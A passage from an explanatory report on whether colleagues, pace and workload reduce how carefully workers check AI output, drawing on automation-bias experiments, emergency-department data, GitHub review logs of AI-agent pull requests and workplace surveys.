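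Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* calls manager support the strongest driver of widespread adoption. In organisations that have adopted AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. The first group was about 1.8 times as likely to use AI frequently, and its odds of doing so were about 4.5 times as high. Readers who compare the 1.8 figure with Microsoft's "216% higher odds" could wrongly conclude that managers matter less than colleagues.

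In other comparisons, colleagues appear to matter more than managers. PEX Network reports that employees are about twice as likely to adopt AI when their leaders use it and nearly three times as likely when a trusted colleague does. But it may not make much sense to separate the two effects, because managers can influence people through their colleagues. If a manager persuades two people to use AI and a third copies them, the third might not have started without the manager. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also note that engineers may take a manager's use of AI as an instruction, even if the manager doesn't give one.

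Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that some firms adopt it without their workers using it. They conclude that AI spreads both from the top down and from the bottom up.

The Microsoft evidence for peer influence is strongest for people's first use of AI. But according to Makridis, growth in frequent use since 2024 has come mainly from occasional users, about a third of whom had become frequent users by mid-2025. Gallup found that by August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week. Colleagues could still encourage occasional users to do more with AI.

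### When AI use becomes a ranking

Most workers have to guess how much their colleagues use AI. Dashboards and leaderboards make that use visible, and make low use look like a failing. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote figures from Fortune on Meta's leaderboard, where total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens. Spread over roughly 85,000 workers, that is about 700 million tokens each. The top user consumed about 281 billion, or about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, that person's use could have cost more than $1.4 million.

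These figures do not show how much the leaderboard raised AI use, because some people would have used AI heavily anyway. An employee created the leaderboard, so it did not begin as a management target. It becomes one when an employer rewards people for their position or expects them to reach a certain level. LeadDev warns that people then start using AI to make an impression, and Hicks recommends judging teams by their results instead of their usage.

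A ranking can also keep people competing when a fixed target would let them stop. An engineer who has to use AI three days a week can meet that target and get on with her work. If her employer instead ranks engineers by how many tokens they use, she has to keep up with her colleagues, and nobody's position changes if the whole team doubles its use.

Colleagues also learn less from one another's AI use when some of it is for show. An engineer who sees a respected teammate choose an AI agent for a difficult job has some reason to think it works. The leaderboard makes it more obvious that others use AI, but if she sees only that the teammate used a billion tokens, she can't tell whether the result was a useful program or a higher rank.

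Token counts also give people a reason to skip checks. The analyst uses no tokens when she spends an hour comparing a draft with company filings, so she would move up the ranking by using that hour to generate two more drafts instead.

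## Does working in a group make people check less?

The analyst's teammates may have led her to start using AI. The third link in the claim is that working among them also makes her check its drafts less. If a teammate reads her reports before they go out, she may leave the errors for him to find. If his reports arrive sooner than hers, she may hurry her checking.

Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly before language models existed. The experiments on shared responsibility used simulated cockpits and circuit boards, and the studies of pace looked at work with envelopes, sums and emergency patients.

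### Two reviewers and the same error

Suppose 100 reports each contain one false figure, and two reviewers each catch 80% of the errors, independently of each other. The first misses 20, the second catches 16 of those, and 4 reach clients. Now suppose each reviewer relies on the other, reads less closely and catches only 40%. The first misses 60, the second catches 24 of those, and 36 reach clients, compared with 20 if one careful reviewer had worked alone. To match that one careful reviewer, the two would each have to catch about 55% of the errors, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20.

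Each reviewer may have a sensible reason to check less. In the earlier example, a $30 check that catches half of all $1,000 errors was worth doing if more than 6% of reports were wrong. If a teammate will catch 80% of whatever the analyst misses, an error she lets through does only $200 of damage on average, and her check is worth doing only if more than 30% of reports are wrong. But if the teammate makes the same calculation about her, the teammate may also check less and catch fewer than the 80% she is counting on.

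Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a group than they would alone. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a co-worker performs well.

A pair can also do badly without any loafing. Suppose 10 of the 100 false figures look so plausible that neither reviewer could find them. Each reviewer works just as hard and still catches 80, but together they miss about 11 instead of 4. To separate loafing from shared blind spots, researchers have to compare how many of the same errors people catch with and without a partner, and preferably record how hard they look.

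### Crews in a simulated cockpit

In the classic experiments on automation bias, students flew a simulated aircraft. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a first study in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

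The aid failed to announce six events. Students who relied on it missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without an aid missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

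Another study compared students flying alone with students flying in pairs. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest formed 48 two-person crews. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the displays and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. In the version published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions.

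Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If a second person had watched independently and equally well, two-person crews would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each kind, a drop that large would have been hard to overlook, so the second person clearly added much less than they could have.

The researchers counted each crew's errors, not how often each person looked at the gauges, so the result doesn't show that partners made each other careless. A co-pilot busy with sums may have had little attention to spare, or may have noticed a problem and kept quiet. Skitka mentions a related simulation in which pairs of professional pilots also made these errors, but that study included no solo pilots for comparison.

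### Checking after a reliable partner

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked more closely at how people search by asking 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five.

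The students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3. Yet the second group did not visibly search less. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small sharp window across them, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, and by the end both spent about 11 seconds on each picture. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

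If office workers behave the same way, a record that the analyst opened every source would not prove that she compared the figures. But the finding comes from a small sample. The reported p-value of 0.029 is also consistent with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The double check worked well even though the robot's partners were less attentive. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and its partners found 3.3 of those on average, which left fewer than 2. Students who worked alone missed about 20% of all defects, or roughly 19. A very good first inspection followed by an inattentive check can therefore catch more defects than one attentive person working alone, provided the second checker doesn't remove correct marks.

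It is also unclear how much of the drop in detection was due to teamwork. For three-quarters of the session, the robot's partners had nothing left to find, while the students who worked alone kept finding defects. Habituation could explain the difference. An analyst who has read forty correct AI drafts is in much the same position as the robot's partners, even if she works alone.

An earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) used two people instead of a person and a robot. As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, the two checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. This is good evidence that people check less when they can rely on a careful colleague. But the second person probably found few defects, so habituation may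 have contributed here too.

The second checkers checked less because the person before them was careful, so the result does not support the idea that careless colleagues make others careless. If the analyst learned that her teammate never opened his sources, she would have less reason to rely on him and might check more.

### When colleagues set the pace

Experiments confirm that people work faster beside someone else, even when it doesn't raise their pay. In *Clean Evidence on Peer Effects*, Falk and Ichino (2006) paid people a fixed amount to fill envelopes, either alone or with another person in the room. Those in pairs filled more, and the least productive responded most to the other person's behaviour. In an earlier version, *Clean Evidence on Peer Pressure*, Ichino and Falk (2003) told some participants how many envelopes invented colleagues had filled, and the less productive ones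 responded to that too.

Mas and Moretti report that a 10% rise in a peer's output raised a person's own by 1.4% in Falk and Ichino's experiment, similar to the 1.7% for supermarket cashiers. Slower cashiers accounted for most of the response, and cashiers reacted more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. Mas and Moretti measured speed as items scanned per second, which would not show whether the faster cashiers charged customers the wrong amount more often.

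In *Feedback and Incentives*, Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009) counted mistakes as well as output. They paired 208 students, who spent 20 minutes adding sets of four two-digit numbers in their heads. Some students earned 10 cents for each correct answer. In other pairs, the student with more correct answers won a €17 prize. While they worked, students saw their partner's score continuously, once at the halfway point, or not at all.

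Constantly seeing their partner's score made students less accurate without making them answer more questions. Among those paid per answer, the partner who finished behind submitted about 84 answers with or without the score on screen. With it on screen, the share of wrong answers rose from 12.5% to 18.9%, or from about 10 mistakes to 16. In the competition, it rose from 12.5% to 20.4%. Seeing the score only once, at halfway, had no significant effect on mistakes.

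When Eriksson and colleagues doubled the pay per answer in an extra session with 16 students, output hardly changed, so most students were probably already working as fast as they could. Watching a partner pull ahead may therefore have added stress without making them faster. This fits the earlier suggestion that the police call handlers could take more calls without harm because they had spare capacity. But the students had no separate check to skip, and their mistakes may have come from poor concentration, which more time for checking might not have fixed.

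Doctors in hospital emergency departments can order or skip tests that are something like a check on their diagnosis. For example, a doctor who suspects indigestion can order a scan in case the pain has a more dangerous cause. Silver (2016), in *Essays on Labor Economics and Health Care*, used records of 19 million visits to 137 emergency departments in New York State. The doctors treat their own patients but work alongside one to three other doctors, and the group changes from shift to shift. Silver compared how the same doctor worked in different groups.

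A typical doctor worked 12.6% faster and spent 2.9% less on tests and other care when working with a markedly faster group of colleagues. Silver estimates that when colleagues caused doctors to work 10% faster, deaths within 30 days among the patients at greatest risk rose by 0.17 percentage points from the usual 4.2%, or from 42 to about 44 per 1,000 patients. Among high-risk patients with vague symptoms, deaths rose by an estimated 20% or so.

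The harm was concentrated among patients of doctors who already worked fast. Slower doctors could speed up with no measurable effect on deaths, apparently because some of their extra time and tests had achieved little. The published version, *Haste or Waste?* (Silver, 2021), concludes that the cutbacks caused by faster colleagues greatly reduced the quality of care.

This is the strongest evidence that colleagues' pace can cut into careful work, with serious results. Silver did not assign doctors to teams at random, but found little sign that fast-paced teams received healthier or sicker patients. The records do not show whether the doctors felt pressured, though, and faster colleagues could affect care in other ways, such as by occupying the scanner. A doctor who orders fewer scans also may not become more willing to accept an AI's answer. Still, if the analyst's source check is like a scan,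 she could safely drop it only if it had rarely turned up anything useful.

### Telling people to check

Telling people to check did little in the cockpit experiment, though an employer might try it if pace or shared responsibility reduces checking. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also had to verify them, but first learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. The table shows how many of the aid's six wrong instructions each group followed.

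| What students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must verify, and people tend to over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the training about automation bias reliably reduced how many wrong instructions students followed, and students who received it still followed more than two-fifths of them. The training did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but this had no effect on how many wrong ones they followed.

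In a later study in the report, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a cockpit where the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. Students generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they looked and trusted the computer more. Reminding the analyst that company filings are more reliable than AI wouldn't solve the problem if she already knows this and doesn't open them.

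Making people answerable for their work has had mixed results. In a simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, requiring airline pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may feel more accountable. In Almog's experiment on Upwork, workers took less of the AI's advice when an evaluator could see their reliance, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

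Some of the pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had not been there. So people can sincerely describe a check they did not make.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback with a chatbot

More recent experiments replace the cockpit aid with a language model. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They solved reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. They could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

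People used the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, access to it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with no AI. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", the idea Cassee and colleagues applied to software students. It closely resembles following wrong instructions in the cockpit, except that the chatbot's users had no reliable gauges to consult and had to work out the answer themselves.

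In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit made the task harder, lowering accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%, but it did not reliably make participants more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong advice. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 75% of the time without the limit and 72% of the time with the limit.

This appears to conflict with the pathology experiment described earlier, in which time pressure made people move closer to the AI's estimate. The chatbot's users had to open it, ask a question and read the reply within the 30 seconds, so using it took up some of their time. They also followed most of its wrong answers even without a time limit, which left less room for an increase. The analyst's situation may be different because her AI draft is already finished, so relying on it takes no extra time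 and skipping the check saves some.

Pay and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

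Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also combined pay with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. If the feedback caused most of the improvement, employers would find it hard to copy. Participants heard about a mistake within seconds, but the analyst may hear about a false revenue figure only when a client complains months later, or never.

### The missing experiment

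To test the third link directly, researchers would have to vary what colleagues do with AI, or how much they produce with it, and measure how carefully people check AI output. No experiment that did both has come to light. The studies closest to it each lack something:

| Study | What differed about other people | What people could check | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, crews | Whether a partner was present | Instructions from a cockpit aid | Errors |
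| Cymek and colleagues | Nothing; the partner was a robot | A robot's inspection | Search effort and errors |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Whether they saw a partner's score | Their own sums | Output and errors |
| Almog | Whether an evaluator saw their reliance | An AI's picture labels | Reliance and accuracy |
| Shaw and Nave | Nothing; people worked alone | A chatbot's answers | Use of advice and accuracy |

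Other recent research leaves the same gap. The experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* mostly vary what users see on the screen, such as disclaimers, explanations or highlighted text. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studies how a chatbot's warmth and users' own characteristics affect whether they verify or accept its answers. It also cites a finding that almost 90% of chatbot statements in information searches contain claims worth checking, far more than anyone could realistically verify.

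*Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) comes closer by studying how programming students use language models individually and in teams. It cites earlier work on software projects in which students handed in AI code they didn't understand and caused problems for their teammates. But besides involving other people, team projects usually differ from individual ones in size, deadlines and division of labour. To isolate the effect of colleagues, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only what people see others do.

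Researchers could give participants AI-drafted reports with a few planted errors, along with the sources needed to find them. Some participants would see colleagues deliver quickly and others slowly. Separately, some would see that colleagues had opened their sources, and others would see that they had not. The researchers would record both how often participants opened the sources and how many errors they caught, because the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can carry out the steps of checking without finding much. Biswas suggests running studies over several sessions, which would also give habituation time to develop.

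If people checked less around fast colleagues who visibly opened their sources, pace would be the likelier cause. Social proof would be likelier if people checked less around slow colleagues who skipped the check. The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of people who check.

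## Do reviewers check AI-written code less over time?

No experiment has settled whether colleagues make people check AI output less, but pull request records offer evidence from real work. GitHub logs who wrote each review, when, and whether they approved the code, asked for changes or only commented, so researchers can track the same reviewer over months.

The logs don't show how closely someone read the code, and they miss checks that happen before a pull request exists. Coding agents ask for permission to take certain actions as they work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The seven kinds included running destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Developers' overall code-review habits did not predict how often they did this, so reviewing pull requests carefully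 doesn't show that someone also checks an agent's actions carefully.

### Four hundred repeat reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in popular open-source projects. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

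The shift was larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

These are percentages of reviews, not of pull requests. Even in the last tenth, about half of the reviews neither approved the code nor asked for changes. If a reviewer submits two reviews with only comments before approving each pull request, a third of her reviews are approvals. If she later submits only one before approving, the share rises to half, even though she still approves every pull request. Some of the rise may therefore come from fewer rounds of review, either because the code was better or because reviewers looked for fewer problems.

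Reviewers approved agents' code more often over time, but human-written code in the same projects less often. In January 2025, 37.8% of reviews of human-written code were approvals, compared with 30.7% for agents' code. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the figure for agents' code. This comparison uses monthly averages instead of following individuals, so a change in who was still writing code by hand could account for part of the fall.

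### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Earned trust:** reviewers saw that agents' code was mostly sound and sensibly became readier to approve it.
- **Workload:** reviewers had a growing backlog and cleared it by approving more.
- **Habituation:** after many uneventful reviews, reviewers stopped looking so hard.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, with growing workload as a secondary factor. Their main reason is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points tended to write about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as before. They argue that if earned trust were the only cause, reviewers would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

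Fewer comments are weaker evidence of less checking than they seem. Reviewers comment when they find something wrong, so better code would also lead to fewer comments. A sensible reviewer also has less reason to look hard when errors become rarer. In the hypothetical example below, a reviewer sees 100 pull requests early on and another 100 later.

| | Early | Later, if the code improves | Later, if her attention fades |
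|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pull requests | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Faulty ones she catches | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Pull requests she approves | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Faulty ones she approves | 10 | 8 | 18 |

In both cases the log would show approvals rising from 60 to 68 and objections falling from 40 to 32. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know how many faulty changes reviewers approved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that the agents received updates during 2025.

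The study's other checks narrow the possible explanations a little. Median pull request size stayed flat, so reviewers were not simply getting smaller changes. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rates rose by about 9 percentage points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex. This suggests that the reviewers changed, not just one product, although all three products may have improved.

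Yu and colleagues also report that approval was more closely associated with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each reviewer completes more reviews as time passes.

The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that could be waiting time, which would fit a growing backlog. But a backlog alone should have made reviewers more lenient with human-written code too, unless they were deliberately giving that code more of their attention.

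### More reviews, but not necessarily closer ones

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend that seems to suggest people review AI-written code more often over time, rather than less. It uses the histories of 2,860 public projects that had received pull requests from both people and agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in these projects had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as the share for human-written code throughout the period.

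The change came from a minority of projects. In the typical project, people reviewed nearly all code every month, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Among projects with agent-written code, the share that merged all of it without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

Both studies can be right, because Agarwal, Miller and colleagues measured whether a review took place, while Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers judged the code they reviewed. The study periods also barely overlap, since Yu's data end in July 2025.

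Suppose a project receives 100 faulty pull requests. If people review 50 of them and catch the fault in 60% of those, they stop 30. If they later review 86 but catch the fault in only 40%, they stop about 34. The project is slightly safer even though each review is less careful. If the catch rate fell below about 35%, the extra reviews would no longer make up for the less careful reviewing.

### Who counts as a reviewer

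Agarwal, Miller and colleagues show that a result can reverse depending on whether researchers count the agent as an author or a tool. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, reads the result and merges it, she has reviewed someone else's work under the first definition but only checked her own under the second. The table gives their figures for merged pull requests, averaged across projects.

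| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer counts as the author, 25.4% of agent-written pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If she counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, the agent-written figure jumps to 65.5%. (The share with no human review is higher here than the 14% above because every project counts equally and the average includes the early months.)

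The same problem affects a result in *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026). When people worked with an AI agent, 79.0% of their merged pull requests had no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% for people working without AI. The figure was below 2% when agents opened pull requests under their own accounts, but in those cases feedback from the person who had put the agent to work counted as outside feedback.

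The two kinds of AI pull request combined come to about 64%, still more than three times the figure for human-written code. The definition therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

Gao and colleagues also found that newcomers to a project received the least scrutiny when they used AI. Among contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, 87% of merged AI-assisted pull requests drew no outside feedback, compared with 23% of those written without AI. With human-written code, maintainers were most careful with newcomers, as one would expect. Gao and colleagues suggest the AI-assisted changes may have been easy ones, but did not test this.

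Review rates also depend on which projects are studied. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no review from either a person or an AI. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of human-written ones. Their counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written pull requests in those projects and 31% of human-written ones.

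People's behavior in those reviews differed more. On agent-written code, 26% of their comments gave instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written code. A developer who tells an agent to fix a failing test has taken part in the review, but she may not have judged the rest of the code. Duma and colleagues put nearly all other comments in a general category of human review, which includes both a brief "thanks" and detailed criticism, so those comments don't necessarily show that anyone read the code closely either.

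Yu, Gao and Duma all used the same collection of agent-written pull requests, AIDev, so their results are not fully independent.

### When there is too much to review

Open-source maintainers can leave a stranger's pull request unanswered for months, but companies usually have to deal with the ones their employees submit. Early adopters of AI agents at Microsoft merged about 24% more pull requests, so someone had to review the extra ones or let them through without review.

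He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through a much larger increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

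The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number that no person reviewed grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Of these, the number that received a human reviewer's written comments rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled.

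Reviewers seem to be checking all code less, including code that people wrote themselves, which looks more like overload than growing trust in AI. When Hao He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments. If reviewers had relaxed only about AI, AI-written code should have received less scrutiny than the rest.

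Company policy also caused some of the fall. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review doesn't always mean that a reviewer neglected to check the code.

The company's code quality did not visibly collapse. Reverts, which undo merged changes, did not become a larger share of pull requests. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But neither measure would detect unnoticed security holes or working code that will be hard to change later.

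Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports worse results from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, by a person or an AI, in their two quarters of highest AI use than in their two quarters of lowest use. That figure is the increase in unreviewed merges, not the share of pull requests that went unreviewed. Faros sells software for managing AI-assisted engineering, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

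Faros doesn't give a starting level or make clear whether the 31.3% rise was in the number of unreviewed merges or in their share of all merges. Suppose a team merged 100 pull requests, 10 of them unreviewed. If the number rose by 31.3%, about 13 would now be unreviewed. But Faros also found that developers merged 16.2% more pull requests overall, so the total would be about 116, and the unreviewed share would have risen only from 10% to about 11%.

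Faros AI's figures on failures need similar care. It reports that incidents per pull request more than tripled, while monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. With merges up 16.2% and team sizes unchanged, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about a third. The figures may come from different groups of companies. Because AI use grew over time, other changes between the earlier and later quarters could also have contributed to the rise in incidents.

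### How a long queue makes reviews shallower

Developers have their own explanation of how a heavy load affects reviewing. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, used a language model to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the arguments fit together. Their map shows the causes and effects that developers believe in, which later studies could test.

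On the map's main path, agents produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers look less closely, check for fewer kinds of problem, and miss more faults. One developer wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in one sprint (a work period of a few weeks) is "skimming, not reading".

A heavy review load also tires reviewers, which makes them less motivated to review well. Developers describe hours of reading generated code as more tiring than writing their own. Some teams respond by spending more of the week on review, but this can make the fatigue worse. Shallow reviews may also leave people understanding less of the code they have to review next.

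AI-written code often looks clean and professional, which can make reviewers less watchful. But people who have seen an AI give different answers to the same request may become suspicious and read more slowly. The same increase in the volume of code could therefore make some teams careless, while others become exhausted from reading it so slowly.

Many reviewers say they have become more suspicious. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The survey also asked how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. For a change that supposedly tidied the code without altering what it did, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a person and 19.7% from an AI. The questions about AI always came second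 and were worded slightly differently, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit.

These answers seem to conflict with Yu's logs, in which reviewers had come to approve agents' code more readily than human code by mid-2025. The survey appeared more than a year after those logs end, and attitudes may have hardened since. Respondents may also have described how they intend to review code rather than how they review it when they are tired.

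### Rotation, audits and reviewing by risk

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of agents' code. This would make sense if each reviewer's attention fades over their own run of uneventful reviews. But rotation doesn't shorten the queue, and a reviewer who is new to part of a program may miss faults that its regular reviewer would spot.

They also suggest auditing people who have approved many pull requests in a row. A long run doesn't prove carelessness, because if 95% of changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer will approve 20 in a row about 36% of the time. The auditor therefore has to reread the code and look for faults the reviewer missed. Over time, those audits would also provide a count of the faulty changes that people approve, which Yu's study lacked.

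Reserving human review for risky changes deals with workload more directly. The reviewer from earlier, who has six hours for 24 pull requests, gets 15 minutes for each if she divides her time equally. If six are risky, she could spend 45 minutes on each of them and five minutes on each of the other 18.

Proposals differ on how much human review routine changes need. Faros AI recommends human review for security-sensitive and customer-facing code and allows AI review for lower-risk code, but wants every change to get one or the other. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that approval by an AI agent is enough for most new features and bug fixes. It would reserve human review for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

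Some projects already seem to sort changes by risk. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in projects that merged pull requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. But tests may be a poor place to skip review, because they are supposed to catch faults in later code, and a test that checks nothing can make many bad changes look sound. One reviewer in Rahman's survey used to glance over AI-written tests but now examined them with "maximum scrutiny", because they often missed important cases.

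Another approach is to make authors do more before anyone else reads their code. Reviewers in the same survey proposed limiting how many AI-written pull requests a contributor can have open and requiring evidence suited to each pull request, such as a plan for undoing a database change. Many already look for a person who will maintain the code after the merge. Rotation and audits would not prevent authors from saving time by handing unread work to a colleague, but these rules would make it harder. They would also take up some of the time that AI saves careful authors.

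### Volume from colleagues, and pressure from colleagues

There is good evidence from one company that colleagues can reduce checking by giving reviewers more to review. Hao He and colleagues found that reviewers there had twice as much to review because other engineers were submitting more, and that a smaller share of the code received a reviewer's written comments.

It is unclear from the log whether reviewers felt pushed by their colleagues. A silent approval looks the same whether the reviewer was afraid of holding up a teammate, trusted the code, was thinking of the executive's target or wanted to finish for the day. The target also makes it hard to tell whether any pressure came from colleagues or from the executive. Engineers' output rose mainly as each of them started using AI and then used it more, rather than on the day of the announcement, but they were all working under the same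 target.

Many people who reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects may have had no colleague to feel pressure from. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one person both reviewed and fixed the code. Even in small teams with more than 30 such pull requests, most had only one reviewer.

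Researchers could compare how quickly approval of AI-written code rises among people who review alone and among people in teams. If it rises as quickly in both groups, habituation or earned trust would be enough to explain the rise. Within teams, they could compare the same reviewer in weeks when colleagues submit a lot of code and weeks when they submit little, much as Silver compared emergency doctors across shifts.

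The logs could also help test social proof, because reviewers can see one another's approvals on each pull request. Pierce and Snyder followed vehicle inspectors from one workplace to another, and researchers could do the same with programmers who move between projects. If people who join a project where many approvals have no comments soon stop commenting too, even though their review queues have not grown, the most likely reason would be their colleagues' example.

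## What workers say about pressure and unchecked work

Surveys let researchers ask reviewers why they approved a change, which code review logs do not record, and reach people whose jobs leave no log. In several large surveys, many workers say they feel pressure to use AI, and many admit using its output without checking it. But the published results usually report the two figures separately and rarely show whether the pressure came from colleagues.

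### Two-thirds have relied on unevaluated output

The largest study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). A University of Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 people, about 32,000 of them employed, in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG, which advises companies on adopting AI, helped pay for the study, but the university team ran it independently.

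Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating the information, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI. The survey also found that 57% had used AI in ways that were not transparent, such as avoiding mention of it or presenting AI-generated content as their own.

The 66% includes everyone who did not answer "never": the 24% who said they had rarely relied on unevaluated output and the 42% who said they had done so sometimes or more often. Someone who once pasted an unread summary into an email therefore counts the same as an analyst who has stopped checking her sources. Frequent users are also more likely to have skipped a check at least once. A person who skips 5% of checks has a 40% chance of having skipped one after ten uses, and a 99% chance after a hundred.

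Most employees seem to check AI's work some of the time. When Gillespie and colleagues asked how often they took steps such as verifying AI output and considering its limitations, about half said they did so regularly, and no more than 7% answered "never" to any question. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% against 40%). Their heavier use of AI explains only part of the difference in complacent or inappropriate use.

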